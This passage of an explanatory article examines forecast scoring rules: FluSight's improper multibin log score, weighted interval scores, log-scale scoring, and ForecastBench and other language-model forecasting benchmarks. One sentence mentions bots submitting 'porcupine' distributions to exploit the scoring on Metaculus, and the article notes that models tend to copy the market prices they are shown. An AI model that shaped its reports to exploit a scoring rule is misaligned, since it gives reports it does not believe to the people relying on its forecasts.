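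Partition dependence could make the result for merged ranges differ from the one for rounding. If people tend to give each category an equal probability, some of the detail in a finer forecast comes from how the question divides the range. Replacing their probabilities with equal shares within each merged range would then worsen the score only slightly, and might even improve it.

Questions with many ranges need small probabilities, which a coarse scale can't express. On a scale of seven equal bins, the lowest possible answer is 7.1% and the highest is 92.9%, so a forecaster who was sure of one range out of twelve would have to give probabilities that added up to 171%. Rounding small probabilities hurt superforecasters most and often helped everyone else. Because it needs small probabilities, a twelve-range question partly tests how well a forecaster handles them, which a yes/no question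 with a true chance near 50% barely tests.

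## The CDC flu forecasting contests: from bins to quantiles

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run the FluSight contest since the 2013–14 flu season, and once asked entrants for probabilities on far more than twelve ranges. The entrants are research teams that mostly use statistical models or simulations of how flu spreads, not personal judgment, so the contest provides little evidence about how people or language models think. But it is an unusually well-documented case of a scoring rule that gave forecasters a reason to report forecasts they didn't believe.

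In the contest's first several seasons, teams forecast the percentage of outpatient visits that were for flu-like symptoms, both one to four weeks ahead and at the season's peak. They also forecast the weeks in which the season would start and peak. Bins for the weeks were one week wide. For the percentages, *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* describes bins a tenth of a percentage point wide from 0% to 13%, plus one for everything above 13%, for a total of 131.

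The CDC began using the log score in 2014–15 and modified it before the next season, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*. The modified version adds up the probability in the correct bin and in its neighbours before taking the logarithm. In an example from the CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, a team gives 20% to week 44 for the start of the season, 30% to week 45 and 10% to week 46. If the season starts in week 45, the team gets ln 0.6, or −0.51, instead of the ln 0.3, or −1.20, that it would get from the ordinary log score. From 2016–17 to 2018–19, the window for percentages took in five bins on each side of the correct one, so a team got full credit for any probability within about half a percentage point of the outcome. With b for the correct bin and d for the number of neighbours on each side,

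Multibin log score = ln(p_{b−d} + … + p_b + … + p_{b+d})

Higher is better, and the CDC raised any score below −10 to −10.

### How the multibin score rewards a false report

*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) proves that the score is improper, meaning that an honest report doesn't always get the best expected score. In its simplest example, a forecaster thinks the peak is equally likely to come in week 3, 4 or 5. If she reports one third for each, the window covers all her probability when the peak comes in week 4 but only two thirds when it comes in week 3 or 5, so her expected score is −0.27. If she instead claims to be certain of week 4, the window includes week 4 in all three cases, so she always scores a perfect 0.

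The proof turns the multibin score into an ordinary log score. Take any forecast and blur it by replacing each bin's probability with the average over that bin and its d neighbours on each side. The window contains 2d + 1 bins, so its total probability is 2d + 1 times that average, and

Multibin log score = ln(blurred probability of the outcome) + ln(2d + 1)

The last term is the same whatever the forecaster reports. Because the ordinary log score is proper, she does best when the blurred forecast matches her beliefs. An honest report doesn't achieve this, since blurring spreads it out too far. She needs a sharper report that blurring turns back into what she believes. Another of Bracher's examples has an exact solution:

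| Week of the peak | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she believes | 8.3% | 25% | 33.3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Honest report after blurring | 11.1% | 22.2% | 27.8% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Best report | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Best report after blurring | 8.3% | 25% | 33.3% | 25% | 8.3% |

Blurring also moves 5.6% of the honest report to weeks 1 and 7. The honest report has an expected score of −0.447 and the best report has −0.375, although the best report rules out two weeks that she thinks have a combined one-in-six chance.

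The report with the best expected score can also give its highest probability to a week the forecaster doesn't think is the most likely. In a third example, the forecaster gives week 2 a 60% chance, with smaller chances for weeks 3 to 6. She does best by reporting 0% for week 2, about 91% for week 3 and about 9% for week 5, which raises her expected score from −0.417 to −0.256. Most of the probability goes on week 3 because it counts if the peak comes in week 2, 3 or 4.

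Bracher then applied this strategy to real national forecasts that a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the 2016–17 season. He treated each forecast as the team's true belief and calculated the report with the best expected score. Over the season, the altered forecasts had better average scores on all seven targets. The largest gain was for flu levels one week ahead, from −0.30 to −0.19, and the smallest was for the level at the peak, from −0.62 to −0.59. The altered forecasts for flu levels were rows of spikes with gaps between them. They resembled the "porcupine" distributions that bots later submitted to Metaculus, except that the bots put their spikes on the only values that could occur.

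These gains come from one team in one season, so they aren't a good estimate of how much other teams could have gained. Bracher strongly doubts that anyone gamed the score on purpose. He worries more that teams might do so by accident, because modellers often tune a model to get the best score on past seasons. At least one team mostly avoided this by using the ordinary log score to weight the models in its combined forecast, partly because that score is proper (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018, *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*).

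An overprecise forecaster would also get a better multibin score than she deserves. The forecaster in the first example would get the same score whether she claimed to be certain of week 4 because she understood how the scoring works or because she underestimated her own uncertainty.

### Near misses and public health

Nicholas Reich and colleagues, including CDC staff and members of competing teams, replied to Bracher in *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*. They had already acknowledged that the score was improper, but had argued that it measured "accuracy of practical significance". A hospital planner hardly cares whether 3.2% or 3.4% of visits will be for flu-like symptoms. The score is also easy to explain once it is exponentiated. The Los Alamos team's −0.30 means that it gave a geometric mean probability of 74% to levels within about half a percentage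 point of the outcome.

Another argument for the window was that the CDC revises its flu figures as late reports arrive, and the multibin score changes little when the outcome moves by a bin or two. However, the ordinary log score doesn't change much either if a forecast is smooth, because it gives neighbouring bins similar probabilities. Revisions matter most for jagged forecasts, which the multibin score encourages.

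Starting with the 2019–20 season, the CDC went back to counting only the correct bin. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's work and the reply to it. Bracher proposed judging forecasts by a proper score and reporting a more intuitive measure alongside it.

A score can also give credit for near misses and still be proper. The ranked probability score from the previous section does this by treating each cut between bins as a yes/no question. For the forecaster who thinks weeks 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely, only the two cuts between those weeks affect the score. If she reports her beliefs, her squared gaps at these cuts add up to 0.44 on average. If she claims to be certain of week 4, they add up to 0.67, which is worse, even though she still gets partial credit when the answer is week 3 or 5.

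*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) measures a forecast's usefulness by how much money it would be expected to save an official. Suppose she can pay a cost C for precautions that would prevent a loss L if the flu season has a severe peak. She should pay if the probability of a severe peak is greater than C/L. The paper compares her expected expense if she follows a model's forecast with her expected expense if she relies on how often such peaks happened in the past. Most of the FluSight models it examined were worth following for some range of C/L. The best model may therefore depend on how expensive an official's precautions are relative to the loss, which a half-point window can't take into account.

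### Quantiles and the weighted interval score

Equal bins work poorly for counts of COVID-19 cases, which might be ten a week in one place and 100,000 in another. During the pandemic, researchers set up forecast hubs that collected predictions from many teams every week and asked for quantiles instead. The European hub used 23, from the 1% to the 99% quantile. FluSight changed its target to hospital admissions in 2021–22 and now scores quantiles too.

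The log score isn't easy to apply to quantiles, because they don't give the probability density at the outcome. Bracher and Reich, who had been on opposite sides of the earlier exchange, joined Evan Ray and Tilmann Gneiting to describe an alternative, the weighted interval score (WIS), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2021). It treats the quantiles as a median, m, and K intervals around it. If x is the outcome, interval k should contain x with probability 1 − αₖ, and ISₖ is its interval score, then

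WIS = [½|x − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

Multiplying an interval score by α/2 gives α/2 times the interval's width, plus the distance from the interval to the outcome if the outcome falls outside it. Each unit of width therefore adds less to the score at higher confidence levels, where α is smaller.

Suppose a forecaster predicts a state's flu admissions for next week. Her median is 200, her 50% interval is 170 to 240, and her 90% interval is 120 to 320. The state reports 260.

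| Part of the forecast | Spread | Underprediction | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | ½ × 60 = 30 | 0 |
| 50% interval | 0.25 × 70 = 17.5 | 260 − 240 = 20 | 0 |
| 90% interval | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, divided by 2.5 | 11 | 20 | 0 |

Her WIS is 31 admissions, and lower is better. If she had put all five quantiles at 200, her score would have been 60, the distance between her guess and the outcome.

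The WIS is also twice the average pinball loss over the quantiles. It therefore approximates the CRPS, which covers all quantile levels, and the approximation improves as teams give a larger number of evenly spaced quantiles. A contest that collects 23 quantiles can measure nearly the same thing as one that collects full distributions.

The split into spread, underprediction and overprediction helps to diagnose a forecaster's mistakes, but it differs from Murphy's split into calibration and discrimination. Even a forecaster whose distributions are exactly right will sometimes see outcomes outside her intervals. If those distributions are normal and she gives many quantiles, about 41% of her average score will come from spread, and the rest will be divided equally between underprediction and overprediction. If underprediction is much larger than overprediction over many independent outcomes,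 that suggests the forecasts are too low. If both are large compared with the spread, the forecasts are probably too narrow.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten seasons of the contest. Statistical models generally did better than machine learning models and simulations of the epidemic in the seasons when teams forecast outpatient visits, but the recent seasons of hospital forecasts showed no consistent difference. The target, the answer format and the scoring method all changed between the two periods, and teams had more years to improve their models, so the comparison can't show whether the new format affected the result.

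### Scoring on a log scale

The WIS and CRPS are in the same units as the outcome, so when outcomes differ greatly in size, the largest can dominate an average score. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) starts from the average CRPS of a forecaster whose normal distributions are exactly right, which is the standard deviation divided by √π. Suppose her standard deviation is always 20% of the expected number of cases. Her average CRPS is about 11 in a place where she expects 100 cases and about 11,300 where she expects 100,000. She forecasts both equally well, but the second place counts a thousand times as much in her overall average.

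They address this by taking the logarithm of the forecast and the outcome before calculating the score. The forecaster's average CRPS is then about 0.11 in both places. For small errors, the difference between the two logarithms is close to the percentage error, so a forecast that is 10% too high has an error of ln 1.1, or 0.095, whatever the size of the outbreak.

The log scale also suits the way epidemics grow. Suppose a place has 1,000 cases a week, and two weeks later it has 2,000. One forecaster predicted that cases would stay at 1,000, and another that they would reach 4,000. The second forecaster's error is twice as large when measured in cases. On the log scale, both have an error of ln 2, or 0.69, because they were wrong about the growth rate by the same amount. Dividing by two weeks gives the error in the average weekly growth rate, 0.35.

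Bosse and colleagues compared raw and log-scale scores for forecasts of cases and deaths in 32 European locations over 92 weeks, using the seven models that submitted most regularly to the European hub. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, raw scores were about 7.5 times as high when the median forecast was ten times as high. On the log scale, scores depended only slightly on the size of the forecast, and forecasts of small numbers tended to score worse.

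The rankings changed noticeably, though the hub's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, ranked first on both scales. The ILM-EKF model did better for cases on the log scale, which penalized its overpredictions less. The hub's simple baseline model did worse because it often gave substantial probability to numbers near zero, which makes a forecast extremely wide in relative terms. For a single outcome, the two scales usually ranked the models in much the same order, so the overall rankings changed mainly because the log scale gave more weight to different weeks and places.

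The raw scale penalized forecasts most for predicting further growth after cases had peaked. The log scale gave more weight to missing the start of a new wave, when cases were still low. Health officials might reasonably care more about either mistake. Bracher, Ray and colleagues argued that large outbreaks should count more because they matter more to public health, while Bosse and colleagues pointed out that officials may particularly want to know when numbers are about to rise from a low level. Both versions of the score are proper, so the change in rankings doesn't show which mistake should count more.

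Zero has no logarithm, so researchers also have to decide how to handle zeros. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every number first. When they added 0.001 instead, the places with the fewest cases had the most influence on the average score, and when they added a very large number, the result was almost the same as with no logarithm. Taking the logarithm after calculating the CRPS, instead of before, makes the score improper. In a simulation where the correct spread was 1, reporting a spread of 0.9 scored best, so this mistake rewards overprecision just as the multibin window does.

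The CDC has also adjusted for size by comparing each model with a baseline model, which has a relative WIS of 1 in the *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. Lower scores are better. Models generally scored better in large states such as Texas and California than in small jurisdictions such as Alaska and Puerto Rico. Small numbers fluctuate more by chance, which may make a simple baseline harder to beat in small jurisdictions. Even with a relative score, then, not every place is an equally good test of skill.

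*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) treats this sensitivity to scale as a serious defect. In its example, one forecast of wind speed gets the better CRPS, but the other does after both are converted to wind power, which depends on the cube of the speed, even though the conversion doesn't change the information in the forecasts. The difference between two forecasters' log scores stays the same, because both densities change by the same factor. This is a good reason to prefer the log score when nobody can say which errors matter most. If someone can, they can compute the CRPS on a scale that reflects it.

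### Bins as part of the scoring rule

Someone who writes a question with bins makes the same choice of scale, and may do so without noticing. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a place will have 700 cases, another is certain that it will have 5,500, and it has 2,500. If the bins are divided at every multiple of 1,000, the first forecaster is on the wrong side of two cuts (1,000 and 2,000) and the second is on the wrong side of three (3,000, 4,000 and 5,000), so the ranked probability score favours the first. If the cuts are at 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, the first is still on the wrong side of two but the second is on the wrong side of only one, so the score favours the second. The score measures errors in number of cases when the cuts are evenly spaced, and on a log scale when each cut is double the last.

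Bin width affects the ordinary log score differently. If every bin is narrow compared with the forecasts, halving the width roughly halves the probability each forecaster gives to the correct bin, so every score falls by about 0.69 and the ranking hardly changes. But wide bins can hide real differences between forecasters. Suppose two forecasters both expect flu to account for 5% of visits, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 points and the other with 0.3. If a bin runs from 4% to 6%, both give it more than 99.9%, and no outcome could clearly show which had the right spread. The FluSight grid had the same limitation above 13%, where a single bin covered every level.

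Tolerance changes scores even when a forecaster knows nothing. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over 131 bins gets a log score of −4.88 if only the correct bin counts and −2.48 if five bins on each side count too. A contest can allow for near misses without rewarding false reports by using wider bins with fixed edges, but a forecast just across an edge then gets no credit. The ranked probability score avoids that problem, but it depends on where the bin edges are. Log scores or ranked probability scores from two tests are therefore comparable only if the tests use the same bins and tolerance.

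## Yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks for language models

Most tests of language models' forecasts avoid bins by asking yes/no questions. The question writers still have to choose which events to ask about and, when a question is about a number, where to set the threshold. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2024, uses yes/no questions to compare models with superforecasters.

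### How ForecastBench makes and scores its questions

Every two weeks, ForecastBench releases a set of questions whose answers are not yet known. The original design, described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), has two types of question. Market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Software writes the dataset questions from templates and regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of riots.

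The templates usually turn a number into a yes/no question by comparing its future value with a present or past one. In one question, forecasters give the probability that the average temperature in Abbeville, France, will be higher on a later date than on the day forecasts are due. They answer for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Nobody has to choose a threshold, but the questions vary a lot in difficulty. If forecasts are due in July and the later date is in January, the answer is almost certainly no. A share price, however, is about as likely to rise as to fall over a week, so even a very good forecaster can't move far from 50%.

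A question about whether a number will rise also can't distinguish two errors that matter here. If a forecaster's distribution for the change is normal, with mean m and standard deviation s, then

Probability of a rise = Φ(m/s)

Suppose the right mean is half the standard deviation, which gives a probability of 69%. A forecaster who extends a trend too far and expects twice the change will answer 84%. An overprecise forecaster who expects the right change but halves the standard deviation will also answer 84%. If they make these errors on every question, their scores will be identical.

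The 2024 version also had combination questions, in which models gave probabilities for both, neither or only one of two events. The superforecasters didn't answer these, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their separate probabilities as if the events were independent. Including the combinations improved the superforecasters' Brier score from 0.096 to 0.076. The format alone can improve a score, because someone who gives 50% to each of two independent events expects a Brier score of 0.25 on those events, but 0.19 if she gives 25% to each of their four combinations. The best model's score still got worse, from 0.122 to 0.130, so models handled the combinations badly.

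Models that enter in different months answer different questions, and raw scores would favour those that got easy ones. ForecastBench therefore adjusts scores for question difficulty, a change that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger announced in October 2025 in *How well can large language models predict the future?* On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price implied a 90% chance of an event that didn't happen, its score is 0.81. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.64, or −0.17 after subtracting the market's score. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty together with each forecaster's skill. The overall score gives market and dataset questions equal weight.

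In March 2026 the leaderboard switched to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper but soon withdrew the claim. On a single question, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an index of 58 if she answers 70% and 70 if she answers 100%. The leaderboard takes the square root of an average over many questions, so exaggerating hardly improves a forecaster's score there.

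### Likely parity, and Good Judgment's objections

On ForecastBench in 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, clearly better than the 0.122 of the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (lower is better). By October 2025, the difficulty-adjusted scores were 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) tested whether the leading AI entries were as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, which searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These high p-values mean that the tests found no clear difference in accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the forecasters are equally good. On dataset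 questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. A pseudonymous reanalysis, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, gives their index scores in August as 76.6 and 75.6. The human score rests on only 57 resolved market questions. After adjustment, Cassi's average Brier score was −0.022 and the superforecasters' was −0.017, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to −0.002, so the lead of one point is well within the uncertainty. In November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, still cited the July result as evidence that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, and treated its performance on other kinds of question as unknown. (In Metaculus's summer tournament, professionals had a lead too small to be significant, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval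 Summer 2026 Results*.)

Good Judgment disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections can be checked on their merits. In April 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* argued that dataset questions favour AI because they come with plenty of historical data, and that some market questions are "dataset questions in market clothing". After the July announcement, its *Not So Fast* gave two examples: whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment's clients mostly ask about unusual situations with little data, and want probabilities for several outcomes or a range of numbers.

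The company also objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone. The first point is correct, and the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. The second is only partly right, because according to Karger and colleagues, the superforecasters could see and discuss each other's forecasts for roughly the second half of a nine-day exercise.

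The two sides agree that yes/no questions alone are too narrow. Bastani and colleagues list their use as a limitation, and in July the institute announced quantile questions and a new round of superforecasts for the fall. The two sides disagree more about how to interpret a lead on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about unique events. Good Judgment replies that a model can do well on them by copying the market.

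Language models do sometimes copy market prices they are shown. ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price from ten days before forecasts are due, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus calculated that the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, close to what they would get by always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price itself. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none did significantly better after correction for multiple tests.

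Copying the market price can't fully explain Cassi's score of 76.6, since even the newer price from the due date would have scored only 72.3. The superforecasters had also seen the older price. But the result measures improvement on a market price, and is little evidence of how well Cassi or the superforecasters would forecast an event with no market.

### The same format with different questions

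The source of the questions can change the ranking even when every question is yes/no. In the 2024 comparison, the general public's median forecast and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same overall Brier score (0.121 and 0.122). The public did better on market questions (0.089 against 0.107), and Claude did better on dataset questions (0.138 against 0.153).

The ranking of four models reverses more sharply on Karger and colleagues' larger set, which included the combination questions. All four used the same prompt and saw the crowd's forecast on market questions. The last column gives scores recalculated to count every forecast equally, instead of giving each source half the weight. Lower scores are better.

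| Model | Dataset (5,492 forecasts) | Market (897 forecasts) | Sources weighted equally | Forecasts weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.169 | 0.078 | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.172 | 0.080 | 0.126 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4o | 0.186 | 0.069 | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.162 | 0.106 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro is the best of the four on dataset questions and the worst on market questions, and GPT-4o is the opposite. Gemini comes last overall if each source gets equal weight, but first if each forecast does. Neither weighting is wrong, but a reader who sees only the overall score can't tell how much it depends on the weighting.

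The market column also exaggerates accuracy. Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the crowd's latest forecast. If the crowd said 30% throughout, a model that copied it would get a perfect score of 0, although its expected Brier score against the actual outcome would be 0.21. GPT-4o's lead on market questions may therefore partly reflect how closely it followed the crowd.

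### Measuring calibration with yes/no questions

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested the calibration of five models on 300 yes/no questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. All the questions closed after the models' training data ended. Calibration error was the average gap between a model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened. It was 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 39.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, run with extended reasoning. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a forecaster would get by giving every question a 40% chance of Yes, the overall share of Yes outcomes.

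GPT-5.2 probably looks so bad because it misunderstood the answer format, a problem that seems to have affected Karkar and Chopra's news experiment too. Each model had to answer yes or no and then give its confidence "that the answer is 'yes'". GPT-5.2 answered no 231 times but put the chance of yes below 50% only once. It seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so Nel's calculation treated 95% confidence in a no as a 95% chance of yes. The event happened only 34% of the time when GPT-5.2 gave a number in the top tenth of the scale, but its yes/no answers were right about 72% of the time when its confidence was above 90%.

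Nel also reports each model's average confidence, counting a 5% chance of yes as 95% confidence in no. This avoids most of the problem, because an answer of 95% counts as high confidence whichever way the model meant it. The last column below shows average confidence minus the share of correct answers.

| Model | "No" answers | Chance of yes below 50% | Reported calibration gap (points) | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
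|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 12.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 28.4 | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 29.8 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 39.5 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 29.7 | 16.0 |

Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in the last column, so it understates miscalibration. It still suggests that all five models were overconfident, that Claude was the least so, and that GPT-5.2 was no worse than Qwen3. Nel concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration. The three models that Nel describes as having extended or enhanced reasoning are still the most overconfident in the last column, but they differ from the other two in many ways besides reasoning.

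Bosse and colleagues avoided the ambiguity about confidence by asking for a single probability on each of their 1,499 automatically generated questions. Of the five models tested, Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score (0.134) and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst (0.179). In Murphy's decomposition, more than two thirds of this difference comes from discrimination (0.085 against 0.054) and the rest from calibration error (0.013 against 0.026).

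Gemini 3 Pro and Claude have calibration errors of similar size, although they answered different questions and Gemini had the results of a web search. Nel reports an error of 0.120 for Claude. Gemini's error of 0.013 uses Murphy's measure, which squares the gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Its square root is 0.11, so a typical gap was about 11 percentage points.

### Moving thresholds toward uncertain outcomes

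Bosse and colleagues used language models to write questions from news articles and company forecasts. One model suggested topics, a second wrote precise questions, and others checked that each question was clear and worth asking. The researchers told the second model to write questions for which a reasonable forecast would ideally be between 30% and 70%. For questions about numbers, they recommended adjusting the threshold: "Aim for the number with the highest uncertainty". They also discouraged questions about share prices, because forecasters can look up the answer in option prices.

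Moving a threshold this way worsens everyone's Brier score but makes it easier to see who is better. Suppose a number will come from a normal distribution that everyone knows. One forecaster also has information that explains 36% of the variance, which makes her standard deviation 20% smaller. With the threshold at the centre of the distribution everyone knows, her expected Brier score is 0.191, compared with 0.250 for someone without her information. With the threshold two standard deviations higher, the expected scores are 0.0202 and 0.0222. By the rough formula used earlier, it would take about 80 questions to show reliably that she is better in the first case, and about 2,600 in the second.

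Bosse and colleagues' instruction is therefore a sensible way to rank forecasters, but it makes the scores useless for comparison with those from another benchmark. According to Dominus, about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so a model can get a much better Brier score there without being more skilled.

The question writer only partly achieved its aim. Only 29% of the questions resolved Yes, while the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. Either a pull toward 50% or a general tendency to expect announced plans to happen would explain the gap. Bosse and colleagues favour something like the second explanation. They noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No.

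They also tested whether breaking a question into parts helps. For 500 of the questions, a model wrote three to five related subquestions and forecast those before Gemini 3 Pro answered the main question. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, although the research for the subquestions took place two days later, which may have helped a little. The improvement came entirely from lower calibration error, which fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while discrimination got slightly worse, from 0.091 to 0.083. The subquestions seem to have made the probabilities less extreme or otherwise more realistic without helping the model tell which events would happen.

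### Removing the answer options

A yes/no question names the possible event, so the forecaster doesn't have to think of it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, argue that the most valuable forecasts are often of events that nobody has listed. Their questions don't list possible answers. For example, the forecaster has to name the person who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025 (the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko).

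Their other argument is about training. Researchers can train a model on old questions by rewarding correct predictions. On a yes/no question, a model that reasons badly still has about a 50% chance of being right, so the reward often reinforces bad reasoning. Suppose a model that understands the situation is right 70% of the time on yes/no questions and 20% of the time on open-ended ones, while a guesser is right 50% and 2% of the time. The model that understands is then 1.4 times as likely as the guesser to be right on a yes/no question, and ten times as likely on an open-ended one. This argument is weaker when the reward depends on the stated probability, because a guesser that says 50% gains little from a lucky outcome. But as the earlier calculations showed, a single yes/no outcome is weak evidence under a Brier score too.

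Chandak and colleagues ask for one answer and the probability q that it is right. They score it with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

Score = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states probability q, the expected score is 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, which gives a score of p². A model therefore does best to give the answer it considers most likely and report its actual estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

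Rewarding only this score in training made the model explore too little on hard questions. By the same formula, raising an answer's chance of being right from 1% to 5% increases the best expected score by just 0.0024, so finding a better answer earns little extra reward. Rewarding only right answers made calibration worse, because the stated probability no longer affected the reward. The training therefore combined the two rewards, so that stating an honest probability still earns the highest expected reward and finding a better answer earns more than it did under the score alone.

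Another language model checks whether an answer matches the right one, for example by accepting "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" for "Geoffrey Hinton". Chandak and colleagues reviewed some of these decisions by hand and found that at least 95% were correct. Matching allows near misses, much as wide bins do for numbers, but the model has to assess case by case whether an answer is close enough. Chandak and colleagues removed questions with numeric answers, so their method doesn't test number forecasts.

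Asking for a single answer also discards most of a model's probability distribution. Suppose two models each give another candidate 45%, but the first gives Svyrydenko 40% and the second has never considered her. Both submit the other candidate and score −0.20. A multiple-choice question would show that the first model had the better forecast, though the second model would also learn from the options that Svyrydenko was a possibility.

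Open-ended questions can also reveal that an event will happen. One of Chandak and colleagues' examples asks in which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% by September 2025. A forecaster who thought the government might not buy any such stake could learn from the wording that it probably would. The question therefore tests whether she can name the company, but not whether she would have predicted the purchase, which a yes/no question could test.

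Chandak and colleagues built a training set called OpenForesight by having language models write questions from about 248,000 news articles and keeping roughly 52,000 of the questions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on this set and tested it on events from May to August 2025. According to their summary, the trained model matched much larger commercial models of the time in accuracy and calibration. It also became more consistent in its long-term predictions and better calibrated on tests unrelated to forecasting. The training seems to have improved more than the model's ability to match names to news stories.

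### Tests that mix formats

FutureX, a benchmark that Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2025, sorts its questions into four difficulty levels. The description of FutureX in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) gives their weights in the overall score:

| Level | Type of question | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One right answer from a short list | 10% |
| 2 | Several right answers, found by a wide search | 20% |
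| 3 | Open-ended, about something that changes little | 30% |
| 4 | Open-ended, about something that changes a lot | 40% |

The question format changes across the first three levels, but levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in how unpredictable the subject is. A model that scores 80 on level 1 and 10 on level 4 may be bad at answering without a list of options, or the level 4 events may be harder to predict. Telling these explanations apart would require asking the same questions with and without options.

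The weights can also decide which model wins. Suppose one model scores 80, 60, 30 and 10 on the four levels, and another scores 60, 50, 35 and 20. The second wins overall by 34.5 to 33, but with equal weights the first would win by 45 to 41. Guessing also complicates the comparison, because random guesses average 25% on questions with four options and close to zero on most open-ended questions.

Some benchmarks also ask for numerical answers. FOReCAst combines yes/no questions with questions about dates and quantities. WorldReasoner counts a number as correct if it is within 10% of the true value, and does not give the answer a Brier score. Under this rule, Forecasters A and B in the earlier petrol example would both have been correct, although A had nearly ruled out the actual price. Someone who repeated the March average of $3.638 would have missed by 11% and got no credit. A 10% margin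 is generous for a price that usually changes by a few per cent a month, but very strict for the number of cases in a growing epidemic.

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different form of forecast for each type of question. It uses quantiles for numerical questions and probabilities that sum to 1 for questions with exactly one right option. When several options can be right, each gets its own probability, and these need not sum to 1. Some of the questions come from FutureX and others from tests of how well models find existing information, so not all of them are about the future.

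LEAP is mainly a way of combining evidence. A language model reads each piece of evidence separately and judges what it implies about the outcome. LEAP then combines these judgments with a starting estimate using Bayes' rule. This could reduce overfitting to detail, because one vivid article can't change how the model reads the others. LEAP is also designed to keep only one of several articles that repeat the same report. Given the same evidence, it did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration than having the model read everything at once.

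The formula handles disagreement differently depending on the question format, though. For numbers, LEAP uses normal distributions. Suppose the starting estimate for a petrol price is $4.00 and two articles suggest $3.90 and $4.50, all with a standard deviation of 20 cents. In the basic version of the formula, the combined forecast has a mean of $4.13 and a standard deviation of 11.5 cents. The forecast would be the same if both articles had suggested $4.20. But when a question lists three options, the forecast is much less certain if two articles favour different options than if they favour the same one. Chen and colleagues adjust the weight of the evidence, which may limit the problem, but conflicting evidence about a number could still make the forecast too precise.

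### Can scores be compared across formats?

Benchmark makers could try to put all formats on one scale by measuring how much of the possible improvement a forecaster achieves, from 0% for someone with only public knowledge to 100% for someone with perfect foresight. The rows below test this scale on the forecaster from the threshold example, whose information explains 36% of the variance. Her knowledge is the same in every row, and the number she is forecasting has a standard deviation of 1 given only public knowledge.

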